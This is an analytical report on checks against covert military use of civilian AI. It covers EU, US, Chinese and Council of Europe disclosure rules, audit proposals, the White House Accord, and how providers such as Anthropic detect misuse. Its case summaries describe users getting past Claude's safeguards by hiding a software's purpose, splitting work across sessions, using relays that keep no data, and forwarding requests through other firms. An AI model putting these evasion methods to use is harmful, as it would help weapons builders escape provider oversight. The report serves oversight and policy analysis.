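# Audits, disclosure rules and oversight as checks on secret military use of civilian AI

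## How civilian AI reaches military users, and from whom the use is hidden

Military use of civilian AI is covert when armed forces or military intelligence services use AI developed mainly for commercial or public customers in a way that at least one party with an interest in knowing does not know about. Such use may be lawful or unlawful. Civilian AI includes both the model and the cloud service that runs it, and the provider is the company that develops the model or runs the service.

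Several kinds of check might reveal secret military use of civilian AI. Disclosure rules are legal, contractual or voluntary duties to publish or file information about an AI system or its use. Oversight bodies, such as legislative committees, inspectors and courts, have authority to examine what a government does. Verification is a check by one state or an international body that another state is keeping a commitment. An audit is a formal review of whether an organisation or system conforms to a standard. Auditability is how far an independent party can establish, from records or tests, what a system is and how people have used it.

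Civilian AI reaches military users because the same product can serve civilian and military customers. Most of the systems in question are general-purpose models, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines by their ability to perform many tasks instead of one specialised function. A model that summarises insurance claims can also summarise intercepted messages. Technology with both civilian and military applications is called dual use, and AI is an extreme case. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) describe the gap between AI's civilian and military applications as unusually small, and add that researchers often do not know that their work may shape combat.

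An army that wants a modified AI model rarely has to build one from scratch. It can fine-tune an existing model, which means training it on additional data to adapt it to a task. This costs a small fraction of the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to develop a leading model. Military adaptation covers fine-tuning and other changes, such as altering which requests the model refuses or connecting it to military data.

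How much a provider can see depends on where the model runs. Most customers reach a model over the internet, through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests. The model runs on the provider's computers, so every request passes through them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numerical parameters produced by training, and anyone can download and run them without the developer's knowledge. A classified network is a government computer network for secret information, open only to people with security clearance. The US military grades these networks by "Impact Level". Level 6 handles secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026).

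### Five routes, and who holds the records

The simplest route is an ordinary customer account. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an unnamed US official who pays for Claude, Anthropic's model, and gets as much work done in 20 minutes at home as in four hours on government systems. The official did not describe the work. Anthropic, but not the official's employer, would hold the usage logs, which record who used the system, when, how much and, where the company retains them, the questions and answers. But a personal subscription need not show that its owner works in defence, so Anthropic may have no reason to look at the logs.

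Some civilian AI reaches military users through government contracts. In 2025 Anthropic announced a two-year agreement with the US Department of Defense, worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data". Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* announced models that refuse less when handling classified material. Agencies had already deployed them when the public learned of them. In May 2026 the Department of Defense, now called the War Department, released *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. It listed eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, that would put their AI on Level 6 and Level 7 networks for "lawful operational use", but did not describe the operations.

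The Pentagon also runs an unclassified portal, GenAI.mil, where ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The department counted more than 1.3 million users and tens of millions of prompts in the portal's first five months, so it evidently keeps usage records of some kind.

The government keeps the logs on classified networks. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into its models and no way to shut them down once the Pentagon has deployed them, according to Axios (2026), in *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings*. The company had an interest in saying so, since the Pentagon was calling it a security risk at the time, but the statement is consistent with what one would expect of a closed network. A provider in this position still has the contract,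 its knowledge of the model it adapted, and whatever its customers choose to tell it.

Some models reach the military inside another contractor's product. The best-known case is the Maven Smart System, made by the data-analysis company Palantir. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) describes it as helping frontline operators identify and strike targets. Anthropic had said that Palantir integrated Claude into its workflows on classified networks. Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael told reporters that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved to other companies' models months before September 2026. Because the product kept its name, someone who knew only that a unit used Maven would not have known whose model was inside, or that the model had changed. The records are scattered too. The contractor knows how it built the model into the product and the military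 knows what operators did with it, while the model's developer may have little more than a sales record with the contractor.

Once a user downloads an open-weight model, the developer has almost no further role. It cannot recall the weights after release, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that monitoring their use is harder than for closed models. Any usage logs are on the user's own machines. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper by a Harvard study group, reports that researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China used a model from the company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. Relying on a study from a Washington think tank, Küsters and Conradie describe Russia's military as currently dependent on open-weight civilian models from other countries. In the United States, Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Defense Llama, from the contractor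 Scale AI, among the command systems that companies had publicly demonstrated by 2024. An army also gives up little performance by using open-weight models. The safety report estimates that the leading ones were less than a year behind the best closed models at the end of 2025.

Armed forces can also rent storage and computing power and bring their own software, as the Israeli military did with Microsoft's cloud. The cloud company knows who holds the account, what they are billed, and how much storage and processor time they use, but it may not see the content or which model the customer is running. This arrangement extends to secret work. For example, Oracle (2026) published an agreement to deploy its AI on the Pentagon's classified cloud networks.

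These routes can combine. Anthropic's models for national security customers, for example, run on infrastructure from Amazon's cloud business. A model developer, a contractor, a cloud company and an agency may all help answer one analyst's question. Each would hold a different part of the record, and possibly only the agency could put the parts together.

### Hidden from whom

Military use of civilian AI may be hidden from the public, the AI provider, the legislature or other states. The public pays for the armed forces and elects the people who direct them. The provider has terms of use to enforce. The legislature approves military spending, but knowledge of a programme may be limited to a few committee members. Other states want to know what they would face in a war, or whether a rival is honouring an agreement.

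A use can be known to one of these parties and secret from another. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records about the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Those companies already knew what they had signed, but the news site The Intercept had to sue to obtain the records.

It is also possible to know about a contract without knowing how the model is used under it. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive told the public that defence and intelligence agencies were using Claude for intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation (Amodei, 2026). But Anthropic told the appeals court that it could not see what any particular analyst did with the model.

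Much of this secrecy is lawful and serves an operational purpose. Governments classify how they use AI for the same reasons that they classify how they use satellites. An intelligence service's questions to a model would show an opponent whom the service is watching and what it has failed to find out. Even the model's name can be worth hiding, because an enemy who learns which commercial model a targeting system uses can buy an account and practice fooling it. Secrecy therefore doesn't make a use illegitimate, and a check that worked only by publishing everything would do the military real harm.

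### Five conditions for transparency to constrain a use

For transparency to restrain a military use of civilian AI, five things have to be true:

1. A record of the use exists.
2. Someone independent can reach it.
3. The military use is recognisable in it.
4. That person may report the finding.
5. Someone who learns of the finding is able to act on it.

Suppose an army intelligence unit opens a business account with a translation service and uploads recordings of tapped phone calls. If the service deletes its transcripts after 30 days, a reviewer who arrives in the third month finds only invoices. If it keeps them, its own engineers may be the only people allowed to open the files. Even if an outside reviewer gets access, the transcripts show people talking about dinner and lifts to work, much like recordings a phone company might send for translation, and nothing in them identifies the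 army. A careful reviewer might notice that none of the callers seems to be a customer of any business, but a confidentiality agreement or secrecy law might forbid telling anyone. If the use becomes public anyway, the unit can continue unless the service closes the account, a legislature cuts the funding or a court orders it to stop.

A failure at any one step is enough to stop an audit from restraining the user. Auditability, in the sense given above, covers whether records exist, whether the auditor can get access to them, and whether the auditor can recognize what they contain. Use of a perfectly auditable system could still go unrestrained because the auditor must keep the result secret or because nobody who hears it has any power over the user.

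Publication is only one way to meet the conditions on access and reporting. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that transparency alone cannot justify trust in the most capable AI systems, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They also distrust companies that check their own work. They propose independent auditors with "deep, secure access to non-public information", who would publish their conclusions, summarised or redacted where necessary, and give the full report to company boards and in some cases to regulators. The proposal was written with safety and security claims in mind, and military use would be harder to audit because a company can give auditors access to its own files but not to the army's.

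### What policy has watched for

Whether a record exists depends partly on what lawmakers thought worth recording. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that lawmakers have focused on the wrong risks. They say debate about dual-use AI has concentrated on whether models could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a danger they regard as hypothetical, and has neglected intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance, the military uses with the most grounding in actual deployments.

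Their main example is the computing threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order imposed reporting duties on developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetical operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. When Khlaaf and colleagues wrote, in October 2024, almost no model exceeded the general threshold, so the order's reporting duties in effect exempted the military uses of the day. That count covers only the models of 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in 2025. Two of their objections are less dated. A small model built for one military task can outperform a large general one at it, and would fall below any such threshold. A regulator also cannot tell what a model can do from the amount of computing used to train it. One could add that the figure is the same whether the buyer is a hospital or a military targeting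 cell, because training ends before most customers arrive.

The paper's remedy starts with data. Commercial models learn from large amounts of personal information, and Khlaaf and colleagues think this links data gathered for advertising or search to the target lists of automated weapons. They want policymakers to consider removing personal data from training sets, to require that developers of military systems can trace where their data and labour came from, and to examine whether armed forces should use separate models that are not derived from commercial ones. They see little protection in keeping a model's weights private, because attackers can extract information through ordinary access. That conclusion seems too quick given their evidence, since one demonstration they cite is titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, which suggests that it recovered much less than the whole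 model.

In 2024 there was little evidence that commercial models were doing this work. The gravest cases Khlaaf and colleagues cite are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which the Israeli military used in Gaza, but they acknowledge that none of these is a general-purpose model. For commercial models they relied largely on proposals and sales pitches, such as the suggestion that images from OpenAI's DALL-E could help Pentagon computers see the battlefield. The evidence is now stronger, because Claude is used for intelligence analysis and Maven includes commercial language models.

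Their complaint about neglect is also still persuasive. The risk chapters of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, crime, manipulation, malfunctions, jobs and human autonomy. None covers military surveillance or targeting, although the report is limited to emerging risks and is meant to complement other work. A fair defence of the thresholds is that they addressed the danger from anyone who obtained a powerful model, and that a government does not need a reporting rule to learn what its own army is doing. But a member of the public, or a provider whose model had gone into a contractor's product, would have learned nothing about surveillance or targeting from a filing on how much computing power a developer had used and how it guarded the model's weights.

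## Disclosure laws and their exemptions for defence

The American reporting duties of 2023 applied only to very large models. Later disclosure rules also require disclosure of a system's purpose, the data that went into it and the public bodies that use it. Nearly all of them leave out defence. Some have a national security exemption, a clause that removes defence, military or intelligence activity from a law's scope. Others have no such clause but still do not capture military use, because the duty to file depends on something else, such as the size of the model or whether the public can use it.

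An invented example helps show where each rule stops. A Dutch company sells an image model that counts plants and spots blight in drone photographs of crops. A defence contractor buys a copy for an army, trains it further on several thousand pictures of lorries and armoured vehicles, and installs it on a closed military network, where it finds vehicles parked under trees. The Dutch company knows only that it sold a licence to a contractor.

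### What the EU AI Act puts on file

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies most of its documentation requirements to "high-risk" systems. These are either safety components of regulated products, such as machinery, or systems used for purposes listed in the Act's third annex, which include screening job applicants, assessing claims for public benefits, and several kinds of police and border work. Developers of general-purpose models have a separate set of duties.

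| Record | Who prepares it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation of a high-risk system | The provider, before sale, with later updates | National authorities, on request |
| Automatic logs of a high-risk system | The provider or the organisation using it, whichever controls the logs | Whoever holds them; authorities on request |
| Entry in the EU database | The provider; public bodies also register their own use | Anyone |
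| Database entry for police, migration and border systems | The same | The Commission and certain national authorities |
| Technical documentation of a general-purpose model | The model's developer | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Summary of a general-purpose model's training content | The model's developer | Anyone |

The technical documentation of a high-risk system would be the most useful of these records to someone looking for signs of military adaptation. It must cover the system's intended purpose, its design, the origin of its training data and any changes over its life. Training the system further on pictures of armoured vehicles would change most of that file. The database entry is much less detailed. Annex VIII of the Act requires providers to submit and keep up to date information including their name and contact details, the system's intended purpose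 and a short account of the data and logic it uses.

Surveying crops is not on the high-risk list, and the crop-survey model, which shows farmers where blight is, has no safety function in a machine. The company therefore does not have to produce technical documentation for the model or register it in the database. Someone who searched the database would find nothing about the model, either before or after the army acquired it.

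The duties on general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, do not cover the crop-survey model either, because it only recognises things in photographs. Under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate language, images or video.

If the Dutch company had instead built its product on another developer's general-purpose model, that developer would have a file, but the contractor's work would not change it. The guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original, and training on several thousand pictures would take a tiny fraction of that. The original file must include the developer's acceptable use policy. An official could learn from it that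 the developer had forbidden military use, but not that an army had used the model anyway.

In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lawmakers explained in its preamble that late technical standards and slow national preparations had made compliance more burdensome than they expected. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems inside other products.

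Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* records that, after the amendment, the duty to register systems in the database formally applied from August 2026, although the requirements for those systems do not yet apply. The European Union also shortened the entry for systems that have a listed use but that their provider has judged to pose no significant risk. The database will probably contain little in late 2026.

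The AI Office, part of the Commission, gains sole charge of most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. It can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. If a company sells one model to both shops and ministries, the Office could learn a good deal about its civilian use, but it has no powers over uses that fall outside the Act.

### Where the military exclusion begins

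Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act leaves member states' competence over national security untouched. It also excludes AI systems from the Act in so far as they are sold or used, "with or without modification", "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to any type of entity, so it covers private contractors as well as ministries. The Act also excludes systems that are not on the EU market but whose output is used in the Union only for those purposes.

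Because of the words "in so far", the Act can cover a product for one customer but not for another. It covers the crop-survey model when farmers use it, but not the army's copy once that copy's only use is military. Even without the military exclusion, the contractor's retraining would have been exempt, because Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development work on a system that has not yet reached the market or entered service.

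Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, confirms that the Act should not cover military use of a system sold for civilian purposes, whether or not the system has been modified. Nobody has to apply for this exclusion or tell a regulator about relying on it, and the Act creates no list of excluded systems. A regulator therefore could not use the Act's records to count the civilian products put to military use.

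The military exclusion refers only to "AI systems", while the paragraphs on scientific research and on testing refer to "AI systems or AI models". On a literal reading, the developer of a general-purpose model must therefore maintain its documentation even if armies are its only customers. This is a limited check, because a government could still invoke its national security competence to keep regulators away from a model built for its own services, and the documentation describes the model but doesn't list its buyers.

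Vogiatzoglou doubts in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that the exclusion is as wide as it looks. The EU's Court of Justice has treated security measures as outside EU law when governments carry them out without involving private companies. When a state imposes obligations on companies in a field that EU law affects, EU rules apply and the court can review the measure. This distinction is hard to reconcile with an exclusion that applies regardless of who does the work, and a future ruling might narrow the exclusion. National security is also hard to distinguish from public security, which stays within the Act. The case law has little bearing on the crop-survey model, since no government ordered the company to do anything. It would matter more if a state compelled a cloud company to analyse its customers' data for an intelligence service.

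Recital 24 also covers systems that have both military and civilian uses, and military systems that are later used for civilian purposes. If the contractor markets its vehicle finder to both armies and border police, the Act applies to the product and the contractor must comply, although the armies' own use remains excluded. If an army lends the system to a civilian agency, the agency must ensure that the system complies.

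Suppose border police borrow the model to spot people crossing fields at night. Detecting people for border control is on the high-risk list, so once the postponed rules apply, the system will need technical documentation and an entry in the database. Under Article 49(4), the entry goes into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities may open. The provider's entry also leaves out the description of the system's data and operating logic. The public would not know that the model had passed from farms to an army and then to border police, and officials might not know either unless they asked for the full technical file.

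### Whether checks at civilian market entry come too late

Digital-rights groups object to regulators examining a military system only when it enters civilian life. In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, Besliu (2026) reports that Aljosa Ajanovic of the campaign network EDRi said regulators who start at that stage cannot fully examine how developers collected the data and trained the model, or what they assumed while doing so. Ajanovic wants safeguards on the military systems themselves. Besliu also reports a warning from Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX that armies may train systems on data that would not meet the Act's standards for civilian products, such as classified material or data gathered without consent.

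Presenting the defence sector's case, Emanuele Gambula of Lexify, a legal research group, said defence systems already have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". Slijper replied that military AI keeps changing, so someone would have to go on monitoring it.

Gambula is right that records exist. An army that buys a vehicle finder will normally have a specification, test results and some form of acceptance certificate, far more than the Act required of the crop-survey company. But these papers belong to the army and its contractor, and the Act gives outsiders no right to see them. Procurement officers want to know whether a product works and is safe to operate, and have no particular reason to ask whether the original developer knows what became of its model.

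The critics' case also has a weakness, because the Act requires the technical documentation of a high-risk system to state where its training data came from. Whoever prepared the border police's file would therefore have to account for the army's photographs. However, the army would probably not describe a classified collection to a civilian regulator in any detail.

This dispute is about systems that move from military to civilian use, but the crop-survey model moved from civilian to military use. Any civilian check on such a model happens before the army uses it, and anything the developer filed describes the product before the contractor changed it. Stricter checks at market entry would not reveal the change. A duty to report when a product passes to a military user might, but the Act has no such duty.

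Publicly funded military AI is not much easier to trace. The European Defence Fund pays for FaRADAI, an €18 million project on military AI, and EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million project on handling cyber incidents in military networks. Besliu points out that companies in both projects also develop dual-use AI, and that no EU institution has authority to track the funded systems once a project ends. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the fund's role stops at research and development. According to Gambula, member states keep sovereignty over defence, so the EU can offer shared standards for national authorities to adopt but cannot run a central oversight office like the Pentagon's.

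### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. A state that joins must adopt measures on transparency and oversight, ensure that people affected by AI systems can get enough information to challenge decisions, and report to a conference of the parties within two years and periodically after that. The convention does not require companies to file anything, but national laws that implement it may.

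Under the convention's third article, a state may choose whether to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though those activities must comply with international law either way. The convention does not cover matters of national defence. If a domestic intelligence service used the crop-survey model to follow vehicles, its government could choose to report that use, but the army's use would fall outside the report. The distinction probably matters more to lawyers than to people seeking information, because a government that is free to leave a secret programme out of its report will usually do so.

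### US federal inventories

American federal agencies publish lists of how they use AI. A 2020 executive order began the practice, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. Under an April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, each agency must compile an inventory at least once a year, send it to the budget office and post a public version. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt, as is AI that forms part of a national security system in any other department.

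If the Department of Agriculture used the crop-survey model to estimate harvests, its inventory would list the model. A copy held by the US Army would not be listed, even before the contractor had altered it. The Agriculture entry would stay accurate because that department's use had not changed, so comparing the inventories year by year would not reveal the army's copy.

The public therefore learns from the executive branch mostly what officials choose to announce about military AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a June directive about AI in national security lists the eight companies' agreements to supply classified networks among the president's achievements. Such announcements can help investigators, but no rule specifies what they must contain. Freedom-of-information requests can sometimes reveal more, because they reach documents that nobody planned to publish.

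### Rules that depend on size or audience

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. When any covered developer releases a new or substantially modified model of that size, it must publish a report stating the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

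Of all these rules, the duty to report on modified models comes closest to covering military adaptation. If a company substantially modified one of its largest models for defence customers, the statute would seem to require a public report on what the modified version is for. That report would be limited, because developers may redact what they publish to protect national security, and the definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A developer that redacts must still describe, as far as those security concerns allow, what kind of material it removed and why, and must keep the full text for five years. Readers might therefore at least see that something was removed, which they cannot do under the EU's exclusion.

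New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in defiance of a presidential order against state regulation of AI, according to *In Defiance of Trump EO, NYS Governor Hochul Signs Legislation Regulating AI*. From January 2027, developers of the most powerful models will have to report safety incidents, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Incident reporting is of limited use here because a model that helps an army find vehicles has not malfunctioned. The crop-survey model is also far too small for either state's law to cover.

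China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that the public can use and that could influence public opinion. They do not apply to organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. An army running a model for its own staff therefore falls outside the measures, even without a specific military exemption. When researchers at Xi'an Technological University generated military simulations with a DeepSeek model, the measures would not have required DeepSeek to amend its filing. The crop-survey model does not generate content, so the measures would never have covered it.

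### Federal vetting and the White House Accord

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which the federal government may examine the most advanced AI systems for national security risks for up to a month before their release. Developers take part voluntarily (Newsday, 2026). The order calls for a framework to govern these reviews, and in August the White House announced that the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. A month later, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of advocacy organisations, asked the president to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to new models.

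Under this arrangement, the government learns about companies' models, but the public learns little about the models or the government. Some of that secrecy is easy to defend, because developers can prepare for a published test. But officials could keep the tests classified and still publish the thresholds that trigger a review, as Tech Policy Press suggested. Export controls on hardware already rely on published figures for processor speed. A bill in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, would add transparency duties and independent audits.

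For now, the nearest thing to a federal audit requirement is a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 the president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", usually called the White House Accord. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers. Each company is to monitor its models through internal controls, empower an internal team to make sure those controls work, have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess them, and send the reports to an independent committee of its board. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced any means of enforcing it.

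Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the same day. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

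These audits neither include military use nor expressly exclude it. The Accord calls for controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended, around "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and for assurance that models do not break into computer systems. Because the word "like" leaves the list open, a company that monitors its customers for forbidden military uses could count that monitoring among its controls and have the auditor test it, but the Accord does not require this. An auditor who judges whether the company's controls work is also of little help on a classified network where, by Anthropic's account, the company can see nothing.

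The people supervising the Accord are also not well suited to checking military use. Stan lists Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as chair of the task force that agreed the dates, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, as a vice chair. An audit of military use would cover their own organisations, among others, and they have little need for a company's auditor to tell them what those organisations are doing.

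The signatories also do not match the military's suppliers. Microsoft and Oracle both have agreements to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, but neither is among the six companies with December deadlines. The Dutch crop-survey company and the contractor that retrained its model are not among the six either.

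## What AI companies can see of their customers' use

No disclosure law requires an army to register its use of a commercial model, so the provider is often the only civilian party that could notice. How much it learns from the requests that reach its computers depends on what data it keeps, how it searches that data, and whether a military purpose is evident from what the customer typed.

### How a provider finds a forbidden use

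An engineer at a state missile bureau might open an account in the name of a model-aircraft shop and ask for help with steering software. The provider's servers would answer the request and, under its ordinary terms, store both the request and the answer for a time. A single question about steering a small aircraft is unremarkable, and the engineer's purpose may become clear only when someone reads it alongside forty other questions from the same month, so the company needs usage logs.

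A classifier, a program that recognises a particular kind of content, scores each request as it comes in. A high score can block the answer or queue the account for human review. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on the abuse of Claude, announced new classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development.

Apart from conversations, the provider can see an account's email address, payment card and network address, and which other accounts share them. One account in Anthropic's report had a randomly generated email address, and its operators logged in through the same proxies (intermediary computers that conceal a user's location) as a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned. Signals like these suggest that someone is hiding, but not that the person works for an army. Many people disguise their location with a virtual private network (VPN) for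 ordinary reasons.

Human investigators then read the conversations together, look for linked accounts and try to work out who is behind them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists the company's detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information as sources of leads. A tip from OpenAI, a competitor, led Anthropic to a network of fake accounts in Kenya.

If the investigators find a breach, the company closes the accounts, may tell a government or other AI companies, and then decides whether to publish anything. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking, far more than the handful of hacking operations in its case studies. Anthropic says it publishes the most notable and novel cases, so they are a poor guide to how common any kind of misuse is.

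### What stays visible under different arrangements

All of this assumes an ordinary account. The provider sees less under most of the other arrangements that a military customer might choose.

| How the customer runs the model | What the provider can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Account, payment and network details; questions and answers for as long as it keeps them | The customer's true identity and purpose, if the customer disguises them; work done elsewhere |
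| Account with no data retention | Account details, billing and volume of use; a classifier can still block a request in transit | Earlier questions and answers |
| Government cloud run by another company | The contract, and whatever the customer or the cloud company passes on | The use itself |
| Classified network | The contract, and its own knowledge of the model it supplied | The usage logs, which the government holds |
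| Customer's own servers | The sale, and perhaps requests for updates or support | The use itself |
| Open-weight model | At most, a count of downloads | Who runs the model, and why |

Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines, or what the Israeli defence ministry did on a government cloud that other companies supplied. Providers can see more in some of these cases if they negotiate a contractual right to monitor use.

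A law firm or hospital may have good reason to use an account with no data retention, because it may not want an AI company to hold copies of its files. But these accounts also suit people with something to hide. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute.

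Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. The platform hid the content of its traffic by using a service that retained no data. But its developers also used Claude through accounts outside that service, where they wrote about the researchers who were their customers. This is probably how Anthropic could reconstruct so much. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners that retained no data.

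A ban achieves even less once the customer has a finished product that runs without the company's service. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic closed the consultant's account, but this did not stop the system, which runs on local machines with a local model.

Sometimes a provider sees military work by accident. Anthropic found that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had been forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic thinks probably had ties to the Chinese military, uploaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. A DeepSeek customer was handling data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry. Neither customer had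 chosen Claude, so checking Anthropic's customer list would not have revealed them.

### Weapons work on Claude

Anthropic's report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes it as the company's most detailed account of misuse. The report includes six cases of conventional weapons work (three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen) and a separate case of Iranian naval reconnaissance.

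The group in northern Yemen got as far as firing a rocket. It was working on a guided rocket steered by a phone-class computer, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. The group used Claude in place of software engineers and ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all, partly because the group hid what the software was for and split the work between sessions.

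The rocket test seems to have failed, since the group came back to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon, but says it had a limited view of the wider programme. The group had built simulation tools that work offline, so it could continue some of the work after the ban.

A small team in Russia used Claude to write software for a swarm of explosive drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The team tested the swarm in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. It claimed funding from the defence ministry and other state bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this. Anthropic thinks the members were freelancers, not a state unit. It linked nine accounts to the team, and eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work, so an investigator who sampled one at random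 would probably have missed the drone work.

One of the Chinese users built about 16 software modules for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, and produced 12 versions of the suite. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and several air bases. Account data and flagged content pointed to Chinese research institutions, including the military's Academy of Military Sciences. The user also ran a separate model on an internal network, where Anthropic could not have monitored it, and connected the software to that model.

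Another Chinese user drafted the specification for a system to intercept torpedoes, wrote a proposal of more than 200 pages and built parts of the control software. The user claimed to be a manufacturer in the American defence sector. Anthropic concluded that the work was meant for the Chinese navy, but could not identify the organisation behind it.

The two remaining weapons cases involved office work. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find intermediaries for magnetometers, solar wafers and aircrew oxygen systems, and a Chinese defence writer used it to compile intelligence briefings on microwave weapons. The Russian case was hard to detect because each price request or tender document looked ordinary. The manager exposed the scheme by describing it, in briefings for a director, as a way to get round European trade controls. Anthropic still could not confirm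 that all the final customers were military or governmental.

The Iranian user used public sources to compile handbooks for targeting American naval forces. The handbooks included ship and aircraft transponder codes and a list of personnel taken from the captions of military photographs. Anthropic banned the account and alerted government authorities, but did not report whether anyone had used the handbooks to plan an attack.

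The company says only that it uncovered the four weapons-design cases through internal investigations into suspected weapons development. Withholding the details is reasonable, because anyone who knew what had led to detection could avoid it next time. But without them, outsiders cannot judge whether the classifiers worked well or the users were careless. Several users certainly were careless, stating their jobs, naming their targets or uploading their internal paperwork. An intelligence officer who asked only for translations and summaries would have given an investigator much less evidence.

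None of the seven cases involves the armed forces of the United States or an ally, although elsewhere the report names an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor and officials of the United Arab Emirates. One reason may be that Anthropic does not offer Claude in China or Russia, so anyone using it there breaks the company's rules whatever the work is, and disguising the location is itself suspicious. An American official who uses a personal Claude account for work at home would not stand out in either way.

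### OpenAI's latest report

OpenAI's most recent equivalent report, *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026), describes two propaganda campaigns and no weapons work. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian operators set up a fake research centre in Latin America and forged leaked documents to damage Ukraine's reputation. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles. Both groups reached ChatGPT through VPNs.

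OpenAI saw signs of a link between the Russian campaign and a successor to the propaganda business of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Wagner mercenary group, but did not formally attribute the campaign to a particular group. It did not name an organisation behind the Iranian campaign. The Iranian articles it found date from July 2025 to October 2026, so that campaign had apparently been running for more than a year when OpenAI exposed it.

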